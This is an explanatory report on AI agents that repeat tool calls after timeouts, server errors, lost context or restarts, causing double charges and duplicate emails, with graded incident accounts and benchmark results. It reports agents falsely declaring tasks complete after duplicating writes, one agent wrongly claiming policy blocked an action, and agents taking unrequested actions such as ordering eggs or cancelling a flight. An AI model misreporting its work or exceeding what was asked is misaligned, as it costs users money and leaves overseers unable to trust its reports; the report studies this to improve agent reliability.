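# Duplicate orders, double sends and repeated payments caused by AI agent retries

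## How can repeating one call charge a customer twice?

An AI agent is a language model working through software that can act on outside services. It can charge a card, send an email, open a support ticket or place an order. Agents sometimes perform one of these actions more often than the task required, so that a customer pays twice for one invoice or a mailing list gets the same announcement again. In the textbook case the first attempt succeeds but looks like a failure, and the agent tries again. Engineers knew the problem long before language models could act on anything. Leach, in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, a post for the payments company Stripe, calls it "a classic staple of distributed systems", and by his definition two computers passing messages over a network already make a distributed system. (An API is the interface through which one program calls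 another.)

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, says: "The model never runs anything on its own." To get something done, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names an operation and supplies the details, such as "create charge" with a customer number and an amount. The software around the model, the *harness*, sends this request to the service, which acts on it and sends back a reply. The harness adds the reply to the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes anything further, and the model writes its next step. The cycle usually ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another call.

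A tool call often returns very little text to the model. In the examples in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a successful weather lookup returns "15 degrees", and a failed one returns "ConnectionError: the weather service API is not available (HTTP 500)" with a flag that marks the text as an error. The model has no other information about what happened, so it cannot determine whether the request arrived, whether the service started work, or how far it got.

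### Which calls are safe to repeat

An agent that looks up a customer's balance twice wastes a little time but does no harm, because the lookup changes nothing. Charging the customer, sending an email or updating a record makes a lasting change in the world, called a *side effect*. A side effect that happens more often than the task required is a *duplicate*, even if somebody reverses it later. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, counts duplicates this strictly because "a refunded double charge was still charged."

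Some calls have side effects but are still safe to repeat. Engineers call an operation *idempotent* if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, since a second attempt leaves the status unchanged. MDN's *Idempotent*, an entry in Mozilla's reference for web developers, gives the opposite example of a request that adds a row to a table, where sending it three times adds three rows. An idempotent call doesn't have to return the same reply each time. Deleting a record twice may well produce a "not found" error the second time, but the record is gone either way.

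A *retry* repeats a call that appears to have failed, and either the model or the harness can start one. Retrying is the most common way to recover from an error, according to *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, agent-building guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Retrying a read or an idempotent operation is harmless. Any other operation can happen twice if the retry is a *blind retry*, one made without checking whether the first attempt took effect.

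An agent cannot always tell whether a call is safe to repeat. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a shared message format that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The protocol lets a service label its tools as read-only or idempotent, and a client (the agent's side of the connection) should assume that an unlabeled tool changes things and is unsafe to repeat. But according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, many servers ship without the labels, and clients differ in how strictly they follow this default. The labels are also only hints and can be wrong.

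### The same timeout, twice

Suppose a company's billing agent has to collect $120 from a customer for one invoice. The model writes the tool call, and the harness sends it and waits up to thirty seconds for a response. The payment service charges the card, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the harness. After thirty seconds, the harness stops waiting and records in the context that the request timed out.

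The confirmation of the first $120 charge never reaches the agent, so the model treats the charge as failed and writes the same call again. The payment service receives a well-formed order with nothing linking it to the first, and charges the card a second time. This time the confirmation arrives, and the agent marks the invoice as paid and reports that the job is done. The agent's conversation shows one failed charge and one successful charge, but the customer's bank statement shows two charges totaling $240.

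Engineers call it a *lost acknowledgement* when an action succeeds but the reply goes missing. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the effect channel, through which a call changes the world, from the response channel, through which the agent learns of the change. An agent confuses the two when it assumes that a call with no response had no effect.

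If the connection instead drops before the request reaches the payment service, the service never charges the card. The harness still waits thirty seconds and adds the same line to the context. In this case the agent needs to retry, and one that has learned never to repeat a payment leaves the invoice unpaid.

An agent that sends each charge only once will charge the customer at most once and sometimes not at all, while one that keeps sending until it gets a confirmation will charge at least once and sometimes more. Both are relatively simple to build, as AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* notes, but charging exactly once is hard.

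### What one timeout can hide

A timeout means only that the caller stopped waiting after a set period, so the caller can't tell from it what the service did. Besides the two cases above, the service may still be working on the request when the caller gives up, or it may have done part of the work. Partial execution matters most when one call covers several items. For example, in the last row of the table, the agent bills three customers $120 each in a single call, and the service has charged only one of them.

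| State of the first request | Charged when the timeout appears | If the agent repeats the call | If the agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not executed | $0 | $120, correct | $0, invoice unpaid |
| Executed, reply lost | $120 | $240, duplicate | $120, correct |
| Still in progress | $0 so far | $240 once the first request completes | $120 once the first request completes |
| Partly executed (three customers) | $120 of $360 | $480, first customer charged twice | $120, two customers unpaid |

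The least intuitive of these cases is the request still in progress, which can take effect even after the client gives up on it. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client whose request times out should cancel it and stop waiting. But the cancellation may arrive after the service has finished, and a server may ignore it if the request can't be cancelled. The client should also ignore any reply that arrives after it cancels, so the harness could discard a confirmation of the $120 charge that came a second too late. A request that takes effect after its caller has stopped waiting is called a *late commit*. It can lead to a duplicate charge even if the agent checks before retrying, because the first charge may go through after the check.

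*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of how models handle timeouts, starts from the same dilemma. The same retry completes the task if the first attempt failed and duplicates it if that attempt is still running or has finished unseen. Li defines this ambiguity formally. Let s and s′ be two hidden states and o the response the agent receives. The states are *observation-equivalent* for o if P(o | s) = P(o | s′), meaning the response is equally likely in both, and if every query the agent makes before the effect becomes visible also gives the same result in both. By this definition, the states in the first three rows of the table are observation-equivalent for a timeout. A more capable model gains nothing by reading the error message more closely, because the message is the same in each case. It has to get evidence elsewhere or choose an action that is safe in all three states.

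Some other errors are less ambiguous. If the caller never opened a connection, Leach points out, it can retry, fairly confident that nothing happened. A payment service that rejects a request for an invalid password or a missing field has not charged anyone. An "HTTP 500" error, the web's general code for a server fault, is less conclusive. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat the outcome of such a request as "indeterminate", because the operation may have had side effects before the fault occurred.

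### Idempotency keys

The standard remedy is an *idempotency key*, an identifier for one operation that the caller creates before the first attempt and sends with the request. If anything goes wrong, the caller repeats the request with the same key. The service records the keys it receives, so it can distinguish a retry of an earlier charge from a new charge. The caller can use a long random string as the key or derive the key from an existing identifier, such as a shopping cart ID.

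Suppose the billing agent's request had carried the key "invoice-4471". The customer would then pay $120 only once, whatever happened to the first request. If it never arrived, the service receives the key for the first time on the second attempt and charges the card. If the first charge went through, the service returns the saved reply without charging the card again. If the first request is still running, Stripe can return a conflict error, and the caller should then wait and try again with the same key. If the first request stopped partway, Leach writes, the service finishes the work, or starts over if its database has already undone the first attempt, though the details depend heavily on how its engineers built it.

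Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that Stripe compares each repeat with the original request and returns an error if the details have changed, so nobody can reuse an idempotency key for a different amount. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours, and once it has deleted one, it treats a request with that key as new. It also saves failures, so repeating a charge request that ended in a 500 error returns the same 500 each time. This protects the customer from a second charge, but the caller has to find out another way whether the first one happened.

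The key must also stay the same between attempts. According to AWS's guidance for agents, key generation is "where most teams go wrong." If a program makes a new random key, or one based on the current time, when it retries, it has in effect placed a new order.

The common protocol for agents does not handle this either. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency, warns that the protocol does not directly enforce idempotency, leaving it to developers on the client's side, who may implement it badly or overlook it. A revision two months later made idempotency more important. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client can no longer resume a reply that breaks off partway, and must send the request again as a new one with a new ID. Unless the call also carries an idempotency key, the service cannot tell from this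 message ID that the second request repeats the first.

Whether a key is available depends on the *tool contract*, which is what a service promises about a call. The contract also covers whether the service offers a *read-back* (a query that checks whether an earlier action took effect) and how soon a new action shows up there. Liu and colleagues derive from this the rule that a retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without effect and cannot take effect later. A read-back that finds no charge is not always proof, since the first request may still be on its way.

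### Duplicates with no error at all

A duplicate can also arise without an error message, when the agent sends one request and gets one normal confirmation. Some message systems guarantee that each message is delivered at least once by resending it when its arrival isn't confirmed, which is called *redelivery*. If the service receives the $120 request twice this way, and the request has no key, it charges the card twice. The agent has no reason to suspect a duplicate, and the only safeguard, as Li notes, is a key sent with the first request. The event that sets an agent to work, such as a new order, can also arrive twice, causing the agent to do the whole job twice.

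### Where agents' repeats come from

Lost replies and redelivered messages can affect any program that uses a network. Language models add other causes of repeated charges. One is the *misread error*, in which the model treats a timeout or a 500 error as proof that nothing happened and issues the call again. Another is the *lost record*. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task the harness may delete older parts of the context or replace them with a summary, which is called *compaction*. If this removes the line confirming the charge, the model may find an invoice that looks unpaid and charge the customer again. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposal for how companies should build tools for agents, lists timeouts, ambiguous observations and a truncated context among the reasons why models repeat calls. Its example is an agent that opens the same support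 ticket twice.

The remaining cause is a *restart*. When a long agent run crashes or someone interrupts it, the harness resumes from a *checkpoint*, a saved state of the run. If the harness saved that state before the charge went through, the resumed agent will reach the charge step again. Developers can choose how to handle an interrupted step. In the sample code that AWS publishes for programs that resume this way, the default is to run the step again, which suits an idempotent write. For a card payment, the sample instead runs the step at most once and turns retries off. That prevents the $240 statement, but the invoice may stay unpaid until somebody checks.

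## What cases have been reported, and how good is the evidence?

Several people have described agents that repeated an email, a refund or a charge, but most of the published accounts are weak evidence. The typical account comes from one author who shows no logs and often sells a remedy. The accounts fall into four grades. A *documented incident* comes with records that an outsider can check. A *first-person account* comes from whoever ran the agent, or from the agent itself, without such records. A *second-hand anecdote* is someone else's story retold, or a story with no named source. An *invented illustration* is a made-up example that explains the problem.

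### Twelve emails, three refunds and a test customer

The most detailed account is *I Accidentally Spammed My Only Customer 12 Times in 90 Minutes* by Patrick, who writes as an AI agent that runs a subscription business. A login bug had locked out the business's only paying customer, so the agent emailed him an explanation and offered a fix. A scheduler started a new session "every 30 minutes or so", and each session found the same bug and sent the same email. After 12 emails in 90 minutes, the customer replied, "Stop emailing me until I ask for a reply." The post is undated, but a code sample in it carries the date March 7, 2026.

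No tool call had failed, so the repeated emails were not retries in the usual sense. The sessions shared a file in which the agent had noted the login bug but not the email it had already sent. The bug lasted for hours and needed only one email, but each session treated it as a new problem. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully account for the number of emails. At one session every 30 minutes, about four would have run in 90 minutes, so the agent must have sent about three emails per session or run far more often than Patrick claims. The only evidence is Patrick's own account, which includes neither the emails nor a log of the sessions.

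The refund story has more serious gaps. In *Why Your AI Agent Sent That Email Twice*, Antaeus writes that a refund agent he shipped "last year" processed one customer's return three times. He says the first call timed out, the second succeeded and the third ran into a slow part of the system that nobody was monitoring, but he doesn't explain why the agent called again after a success. He also calls the result "Three Stripe charges", although a refund returns money to the customer and a charge takes it. He names no company, gives no amount and shows no log. He ends the post by offering to review other people's agent failures for $149.

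In May, Pan (2026) told nearly the same story of one return and three refunds, but with two timeouts and no source. Both posts may describe one event, or one author may have borrowed from the other, so Pan's second-hand anecdote doesn't corroborate Antaeus's first-person account. Both accounts should also be read with caution because three refunds could only go through at a payment service that doesn't protect against repeats. Li modeled the simulated services in his experiments on common industry conventions, and his billing service treats refunds as naturally idempotent, so refunding the same charge again changes nothing.

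The $847 double charge is also second-hand. TinyFish, a technology company, writes that "one practitioner" watched an agent charge a test customer twice after a call to Stripe timed out. The retry logic didn't check whether the first charge had gone through. The account is plausible, because this is an ordinary lost acknowledgement, but TinyFish doesn't name the practitioner, date the event or show a log. Since the charge was to a "test customer", probably nobody lost money.

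### Accounts with more behind them

Kalmanowicz (2026) reports in *When Your Agent Gets Banned* that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, banned his company's promotional agent for seven days for posting duplicate content. The agent restarted every four hours with no record of its earlier comments. When it found the same discussion about agent payments again, it posted another comment about the company's products. Kalmanowicz publishes the code responsible, which does post a comment without checking for an earlier one.

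He doesn't show the ban notice or count the comments, though. The company deployed the agent on February 5, and by February 12 he described it as back online, so the dates fit a full seven-day ban only if it began the day the agent was deployed. He also uses the story to introduce the company's memory service. The code makes the cause easier to believe, but this is still a first-person account.

Outsiders can check more in the AI Village, a public trial in which models from several companies pursue goals set by the organization AI Digest. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote on May 25, 2026, day 419 of the trial, that its memory had "failed twice" as a safeguard. The memory contained a rule to look for its own earlier messages before sending another, but the agent hadn't done so and had sent duplicate feedback to its peers.

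AI Digest has another Claude model write these summaries and warns that they may contain inaccuracies, but the logs behind them are public. Willison, a software developer, downloaded the logs to reconstruct how an agent in the trial came to email the programmer Rob Pike, an episode that involved no duplicate. Readers can check the repeated feedback the same way, so it is the closest of these cases to a documented incident, though it did very little harm.

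Developers' bug reports tend to describe the fault precisely but give little detail about the damage. *Multimodal Live API (v1beta) triggers identical tool calls twice in rapid succession*, a post by marcelo7 on Google's developer forum, describes a voice assistant that received the same tool call from a Gemini model twice within milliseconds to seconds. The developer gives smart-home commands and calendar events as examples of duplicated actions. A respondent tried several variations and couldn't reproduce the problem.

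A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Issues with Unstable Natural Language Invocation and Duplicate Tool Calls*, is about a tool that adds customer records. The developer had told the model to generate a random identifier or a timestamp for each request, which helps only if the model reuses the same value when it repeats the request.

Software makers have confirmed some faults themselves. Agno's *Execute each tool call exactly once during streaming* (2026) announces a March fix for a bug in the company's agent framework that could run the same tool several times. The bug arose because several tool calls shared a piece of data by mistake, an ordinary programming error unrelated to language models. Composio's *Tool Execution Retries* tells customers who see duplicate sends to upgrade first, because newer versions no longer automatically retry non-idempotent actions after timeouts, rate limits or server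 errors. This implies that older versions could cause duplicates, but Composio doesn't disclose how many customers had them.

Some repeated calls in such records create no duplicates. *fix(agents): early dedup for repeated mutation tool calls* (kovtcharov-amd, 2026), a June change to AMD's agent software, describes a small model that kept repeating changes it had already made, such as marking an email as read. Marking it again has no further effect, but the repeats wasted about four steps and could make the agent drop the last item in a series of changes.

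The makers' records therefore show that agent software repeats calls, but they don't identify anyone who paid twice. The table lists the accounts that describe a specific repeat or a confirmed fault.

| Account | What the agent repeated | How someone noticed | What could be undone | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick, March 2026 | One email, 12 times | The customer complained | Nothing, though the customer stayed | First-person account |
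| Antaeus, undated | One refund, three times | Not stated | Not stated | First-person account |
| Pan, May 2026 | One refund, three times | Not stated | Not stated | Second-hand anecdote |
| TinyFish, undated | An $847 charge, twice | The practitioner was watching | Not stated | Second-hand anecdote |
| Kalmanowicz, February 2026 | Comments, number not stated | Moltbook's spam detection | Agent back online after the ban | First-person account |
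| AI Digest, May 2026 | Feedback to other agents, number not stated | The agent reviewed its own memory use | Not stated | Documented incident, minor |
| marcelo7, undated | Calendar events and smart-home commands, twice | The developer saw paired calls | Not stated; a filter now ignores quick repeats | First-person account |
| Agno, March 2026 | Any tool call, several times | Not stated | Bug fixed, no victims named | Documented fault |

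### Duplicates in recorded test runs

The best evidence that agents duplicate actions without anyone provoking them comes from a simulation. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied recorded runs of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write short programs to operate simulated shopping, mail and payment apps. One program might put a product in the cart, save a delivery address and then submit the order. If an error stops the program at the last step, the cart and the address have already changed, but the agent often rewrites the program and runs all of it again. An ordinary programming error is enough to cause this, even when no reply goes missing.

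In 13,988 runs, the researchers found 1,897 blocks that had failed after at least one call that could change something. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent repeated those calls. Repeating a call isn't always harmful, so they re-ran a random sample of 200 failures and compared the apps' databases before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run. They confirmed that the block had partly taken effect in 145 cases and could judge the outcome in 143.

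In 30 of the 143, the agent's recovery did something the task didn't allow. Twenty were duplicates. In the other ten, the agent deleted data or made a wrong new change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. The damage remained at the end of all 30 runs. Two language models labeled the outcomes independently, and a researcher reviewed every harmful case.

This evidence is much stronger than any of the anecdotes, because nobody planted the failures and the databases record what happened. But no real customer paid for anything, and the sample is heavily weighted toward older and smaller models. One setup of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, accounts for 77 of the 143 cases, and only 9 of the 200 sampled failures involve models from 2026. Nearly all the confirmed cases come from the shopping app. The figure of 20 in 143 therefore measures how often these agents duplicated something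 after one type of failure in a simulated shop, and it can't be converted into a rate per order or per payment.

### Why no incidence rate follows

Two posts make claims about how common duplicates are, but neither contains a count. Antaeus calls them "the single most common production failure" he sees, and *Agent Idempotency* (2026), an April post on the same site as Pan's, calls them "the most common class of production failures" in agent systems.

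Reports that give dollar figures can also lack evidence. Zender, in *Mastercard just launched Agent Pay for Machines*, cites $47,000 in duplicate transactions in one case and $4,200 in another. He names the agent frameworks but no company and no source. His third example is his own trading session, in which the software he wrote the post to promote "blocked" six duplicates, so by his account none of them took effect.

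Kim, in *What Happens When Your AI Agent Crashes Mid-Payment?*, reports that the developers of a payment service "kept hitting" crashes partway through payments, but does not confirm any double charges. Alderson (2026), in *Your agent just learned to spend money*, describes a shopping agent that charges a customer twice after a timeout, but explicitly calls this a "hypothetical failure".

Calculating an incidence rate requires the number of duplicates agents caused and the number of actions they took. None of these reports includes either number. Counting blog posts wouldn't help, because people write about agents that went wrong and seldom about payments that went through correctly.

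Overspending by agents on language models is much better documented than duplicate orders, messages and payments. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 overspending incidents, each backed by a quoted issue from GitHub, a site where developers report software faults. Two people classified the incidents independently and largely agreed. Khan still declines to estimate how common overruns are, because he selected cases that had gone wrong and could not include closed-source products. The same limits apply to the reports of duplicates, which are fewer and mostly lack even a quoted bug report.

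### The 72 eggs

One well-publicized mishap from November 2026 was not a duplicate order, though it looks like one. In *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, Landymore (2026) reports that the investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs after his agent put four cartons of 18 in a grocery cart. The agent first suggested it had misread a line in a photo of Smith's shopping list. When Smith pointed out that the list had no line for eggs, the agent said it had added them for no reason. The evidence is a screenshot Smith posted on X.

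The four identical cartons appear to come from a wrong quantity, not a repeated order. The agent described four as a quantity it "chose", and the reported exchange shows no sign of an error, a timeout or a second attempt. Removing the extra copies of a duplicate leaves one correct action, but removing three of Smith's cartons would still leave him with 18 eggs he never asked for. An idempotency key couldn't have prevented this, since the first request was already wrong.

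Trofimov and Novikov (2026) make the same distinction in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. They define a *duplicated effect* as two attempts at one operation that both take effect, and they exclude planning errors, such as an agent booking the wrong city. In the complaints reported in Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026), a personal assistant called Instinct canceled a user's flight in the middle of a query and ran up a $200 no-show fee at a restaurant. These also fall outside the definition, because neither action repeated an earlier one.

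### Why cases go unrecorded

A duplicate rarely looks like a failure to the company that runs the agent. In Pan's refund story, all three requests return the standard HTTP success code. The agent usually reports success too, as it did in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate in Li's experiments. Automatic checks can also miss duplicates. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov cite research in which the scoring program of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, accepted a refund that the agent had made twice. Their own rule for spotting repeated calls after a failure found 75% of the duplicates, and missed some because it checked only the first block of code after the failure.

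An agent's records can also show a duplicate that never happened. In *Vapi Tool Call Failed and Succeeded at Same Time*, a support thread about a voice-agent platform, a user saw two calls on the agent's side, but their server had received only one. Larin describes the opposite error. An agent told him that company policy had blocked an action, although it had already created the GitHub issue he wanted. A user who believed that message might ask again and end up with two issues, though Larin reports no duplicate.

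Someone has to check the records of the service that carried out the action to settle such cases, but many tools don't make those records available through the agent's own connection. Trofimov and Novikov argue in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that nobody can verify that an effect happened exactly once if the tool exposes no evidence of whether it did.

The people who could report duplicates probably also lack either the information or the motive to do so. A customer sees two charges on a bank statement but not the agent's log, and may not know that an agent was involved. The company can trace the cause, but it has little reason to publish an embarrassing mistake once it has refunded the money. Research logs don't make up for these missing reports, partly because many of the agents in them never use a real service. Trofimov and Novikov mention an analysis of 95 failed runs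 by groups of agents, and none of the runs had changed a shared or outside system.

### Getting the money back

Macha, which sells customer-service agents, describes how an agent could refund duplicate payments. In its example, a customer reports two $65 charges for the same order. The agent finds the customer in Stripe by email address, lists recent payments and looks for two charges of the same amount at nearly the same time. It refunds one only after confirming that it is a duplicate. This is a vendor's demonstration, not a real case. Matching charges also don't prove a mistake, since someone who deliberately buys the same thing twice leaves the same pattern.

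Getting the money back is less certain if the shopper's own agent places an order twice, because the merchant may see two valid orders. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, from November 2026, explains that banks treat an agent's purchase as authorized because the customer gave the agent permission to buy. It names American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases. The article discusses wrong items, not repeated orders, so a shopper can't assume this protection covers a second copy of the right item.

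Reports on agents' other money mistakes offer little more certainty. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky". Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, writes that right now "nobody has to" repay a customer whose agent ruins a currency exchange.

Better records could help a shopper dispute a duplicate. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, preserves the information each party saw during a transaction, but that it doesn't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. For a duplicate, though, the record might show that the shopper approved one purchase and the agent made two. Kiplinger advises people whose agents buy the wrong thing to contact the bank quickly, dispute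 the purchase in writing, revoke the agent's access and take screenshots of every transaction.

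## When does a model misread an error and act again?

The published accounts rarely show how a model interpreted an error before it repeated the call. Controlled experiments can show this because the researchers decide in advance what really happened behind each error message, then compare it with the agent's next step.

### From an error message to a next step

After an error, the model can repeat the call, check whether the first attempt took effect, ask a person, or stop. If it treats a missing confirmation as a failure, it repeats the call without checking.

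Misreading an error in this way is different from guessing wrong. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) calls a situation operationally ambiguous when two histories, h and h′, look the same to the agent but no next step is safe after both. Formally, A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅, where A(h) is the set of steps that are safe after h. The agent can then do no better than guess. If the service offers a read-back, though, looking up the charge is safe in both histories, so the agent only has to recognize that it doesn't know what happened.

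tianpan.co's *No Results Is Not Absence* (2026) suggests why models fail to notice. An empty reply from a tool contains very little information, and a model trained to write fluent prose tends to turn it into a flat denial, such as "There are no results". This is a practitioner's opinion about empty search results, not a measurement, but a timeout invites the same shortcut.

### How LIMBO works

The most detailed evidence comes from LIMBO, the test environment that Li, a researcher at Microsoft, used in September 2026. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Its twelve task templates imitate office routines. In one, the agent bills two or three customers for an invoice and notifies the finance team. In another, it announces a software release on two platforms, opens a ticket and emails a summary. Li made several versions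 of each template by varying the names, amounts and products.

In most test runs, or *episodes*, LIMBO attaches a fault to one write, such as the second charge. The twelve kinds of fault occur at the service, not in the prompt. To simulate a lost acknowledgement, the billing service makes the charge and then withholds its reply. In a matching episode, the service never makes the charge. The agent receives the same timeout message in both, and the simulated clock advances by the same amount.

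The agent has tools for the six services, a tool that waits, and a tool that contacts a simulated operator. The operator can see what happened to any write that returned an error, and answers after 15 simulated minutes. When the agent finishes, it must report a status of "completed", "partial" or "failed" and list any operations it is unsure about.

LIMBO records every effect in a ledger, and a program counts duplicates from it without relying on the agent's own account or a language model judge. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five companies. All nine were tested in a simple harness, and some were also tested in three production harnesses and with various protective measures. The figures on misread errors come mostly from 7,484 episodes in the simple harness without protective measures.

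The paired timeouts are useful only if the agents cannot tell them apart, so Li compared the first action after each timeout. It matched in 87% of pairs, compared with 82% for two runs of the same situation, so the agents evidently could not detect the hidden outcome.

### Lost replies and server errors

The six frontier models duplicated the write in only 0.5% of episodes with a lost acknowledgement, the textbook case, because after a timeout they nearly always checked before acting again. Their rate rose to 8% when the service carried out the request but returned an HTTP 500 error. The two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, duplicated the write in 18% of episodes with a lost acknowledgement and 47% of those with a misleading 500 error.

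Both groups therefore handled the timeout better than the server error, although neither message shows whether the request went through. This is probably because "server error" suggests that the request failed, while "timeout" only means that the caller stopped waiting.

In one of Li's recorded episodes, GPT-5.4 mini had to announce a release and email the team about it. The email tool returned a 500 error, although the message had gone out. Without searching the Sent folder, the model sent the same email again, got a confirmation and reported the task as completed. The tool's description had warned that sent messages can't be recalled.

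The table shows how often each model duplicated a write after a lost acknowledgement, a misleading 500 error or a batch that stopped halfway. After any of these faults, the agent can read the data back to check which writes took effect. The last column covers episodes in which the request never took effect and the agent had to send it again.

| Model | Duplicates | 95% interval | Task finished when the request never took effect |
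|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0–9% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 0–9% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0–9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 0–10% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 4–24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 6–29% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 11–37% | 100% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 28–59% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 68–92% | 98% |

The frontier average combines models with different results. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both in the frontier group, duplicated actions in more than a tenth of these episodes. Since the whole group almost never duplicated an action after a lost acknowledgement, most of these two models' duplicates must have followed 500 errors and half-finished batches. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, did worst by far. Li left it out of the averages because it completed only 87% of its planned episodes.

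Not every duplicate in the table is a misreading. Some agents did check, but the service's records hadn't caught up yet.

When a request had never taken effect, nearly all of the better models sent it again and finished the task, so they weren't avoiding duplicates by refusing to retry. They also asked for help when they couldn't check whether a request had taken effect. On one LIMBO social platform that can't list its own posts, the frontier models contacted the operator in 87% of the episodes in which the fault hid a completed write.

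Agents showed no clear sign of taking more care with irreversible actions. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated an email or a comment without checking in 9.6% of episodes, compared with 6.3% for reversible writes. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to +8.5 percentage points, so the models may treat both kinds alike.

All these rates apply only after a fault has occurred, so they don't measure how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use. The intervals are wide because the rates rest on only twelve kinds of task. Newer models have also appeared since September. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), a November test of how agents recover from tool errors, includes one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol. But the software around Gupta's agents prevents duplicate writes, so those results can't update Li's figures.

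### The words "exactly once"

Every instruction in LIMBO ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Few people would write that to an assistant, and it may have made the models more careful. Li removed the sentence for six of the models and reran the same episodes. For faults where a read-back can show whether the action happened, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% across 414 pairs of episodes.

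Most of the increase came from the weaker models, which went from 29% to 51%. The frontier models went from 4% to 7%. The overall 22% therefore depends heavily on how many weak models are in the mix, and it says little about any particular agent. (Duplicates from requests still in flight also became more common.)

A single sentence about the goal, with no advice about errors, prevented over two-fifths of the weak models' duplicates. This makes it harder to believe that these models simply don't know what a timeout means. They seem to have some of the relevant knowledge but often don't use it unless the instruction makes repetition matter.

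Other wording changes had little effect. Two paraphrases of the general system prompt gave duplicate rates of 21% and 22%, compared with 22% for the original. Adding a "not idempotent" warning to the description of each write gave 24%, again compared with 22%. But the agents in these comparisons still had the "exactly once" sentence, so a warning might help more in tasks without that sentence.

### Other measurements of blind retries

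Li took the idea of paired timeouts from Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), a preprint that tested five models on 81 templates for software engineering tasks. Each model saw the same timeout in two versions of a task, one where the action had succeeded and one where it hadn't. Sun compared a plain prompt with three kinds of help: written advice, a way to query the action's status, and a stable idempotency key. According to Li, the models retried blindly about half the time unless they had the status query or the key.

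That is far above the 0.5% for Li's frontier models, but the two figures measure different things. A blind retry causes a duplicate only if the first attempt succeeded. In the other half of Sun's pairs, the first attempt failed and a retry completes the task. Li's models were also told to act exactly once and could usually look up what had happened. Sun's result is closer to how a model behaves when it sees a timeout and has little other information.

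Some high duplicate rates reflect a fixed retry rule rather than how a model reads errors. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports duplicates in 53% of trials with "naive retry" on two small Llama models, and in 66% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. In those trials, the rule reissued the call up to three times after any error, regardless of what the model might have concluded. When the same Gemini model chose its own next step in LIMBO, it duplicated in 14% of the episodes that a read-back could settle. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure the rule's effect exactly, but it shows why duplicates caused by a retry loop shouldn't be counted as the model's mistakes.

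### When the prompt offers a wrong key

A model can also understand that the outcome is unknown and still choose a harmful retry. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues asked three sibling models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, to make a single decision after a timeout. They told the models that a lookup had found nothing but might be out of date, and that the first request might still take effect. They also provided the first request's idempotency key and explained that the service would merge any repeat carrying the same key. The safe way to finish the task was to retry with that key.

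The researchers then added one line mentioning a second key, which offered no protection. They changed only the description of this key and collected 40 decisions for each version. Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time. Luna's choices varied with the description:

| Line added to the prompt | Reused the valid key | Used the invalid key | Left the outcome unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 0 |
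| "Alternative key string: key-B." | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation): key-B." | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key: key-B." | 10 | 11 | 19 |

A retry with the wrong key causes a duplicate unless the first request has failed permanently. The unresolved decisions cause no duplicates but may leave the task undone. The "alternative" and "unrelated" versions would score equally well on duplicates alone, but Luna finished safely almost twice as often with the "alternative" version.

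Three new phrasings of each description gave the same pattern. Luna reused the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions when the prompt labeled the extra key a possible, potential or proposed "recovery key", and in 113 of 120 when the label was neutral. The word "recovery" probably made the wrong key look like the intended remedy. Disclaimers also varied in effect. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as "not suggested for use", but in only 25 of 40 when the disclaimer was "not an endorsement".

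In a second study, the prompt listed the possible actions but offered no key. Terra chose to retry in 79% of decisions when "retry" came first in the list and in 97% when it came later. For GPT-5.4, an older model, the rates were 56% and 78%. The order of the list shouldn't affect whether somebody pays twice, though neither rate is clearly better because the prompt didn't explain how reliable the lookup was.

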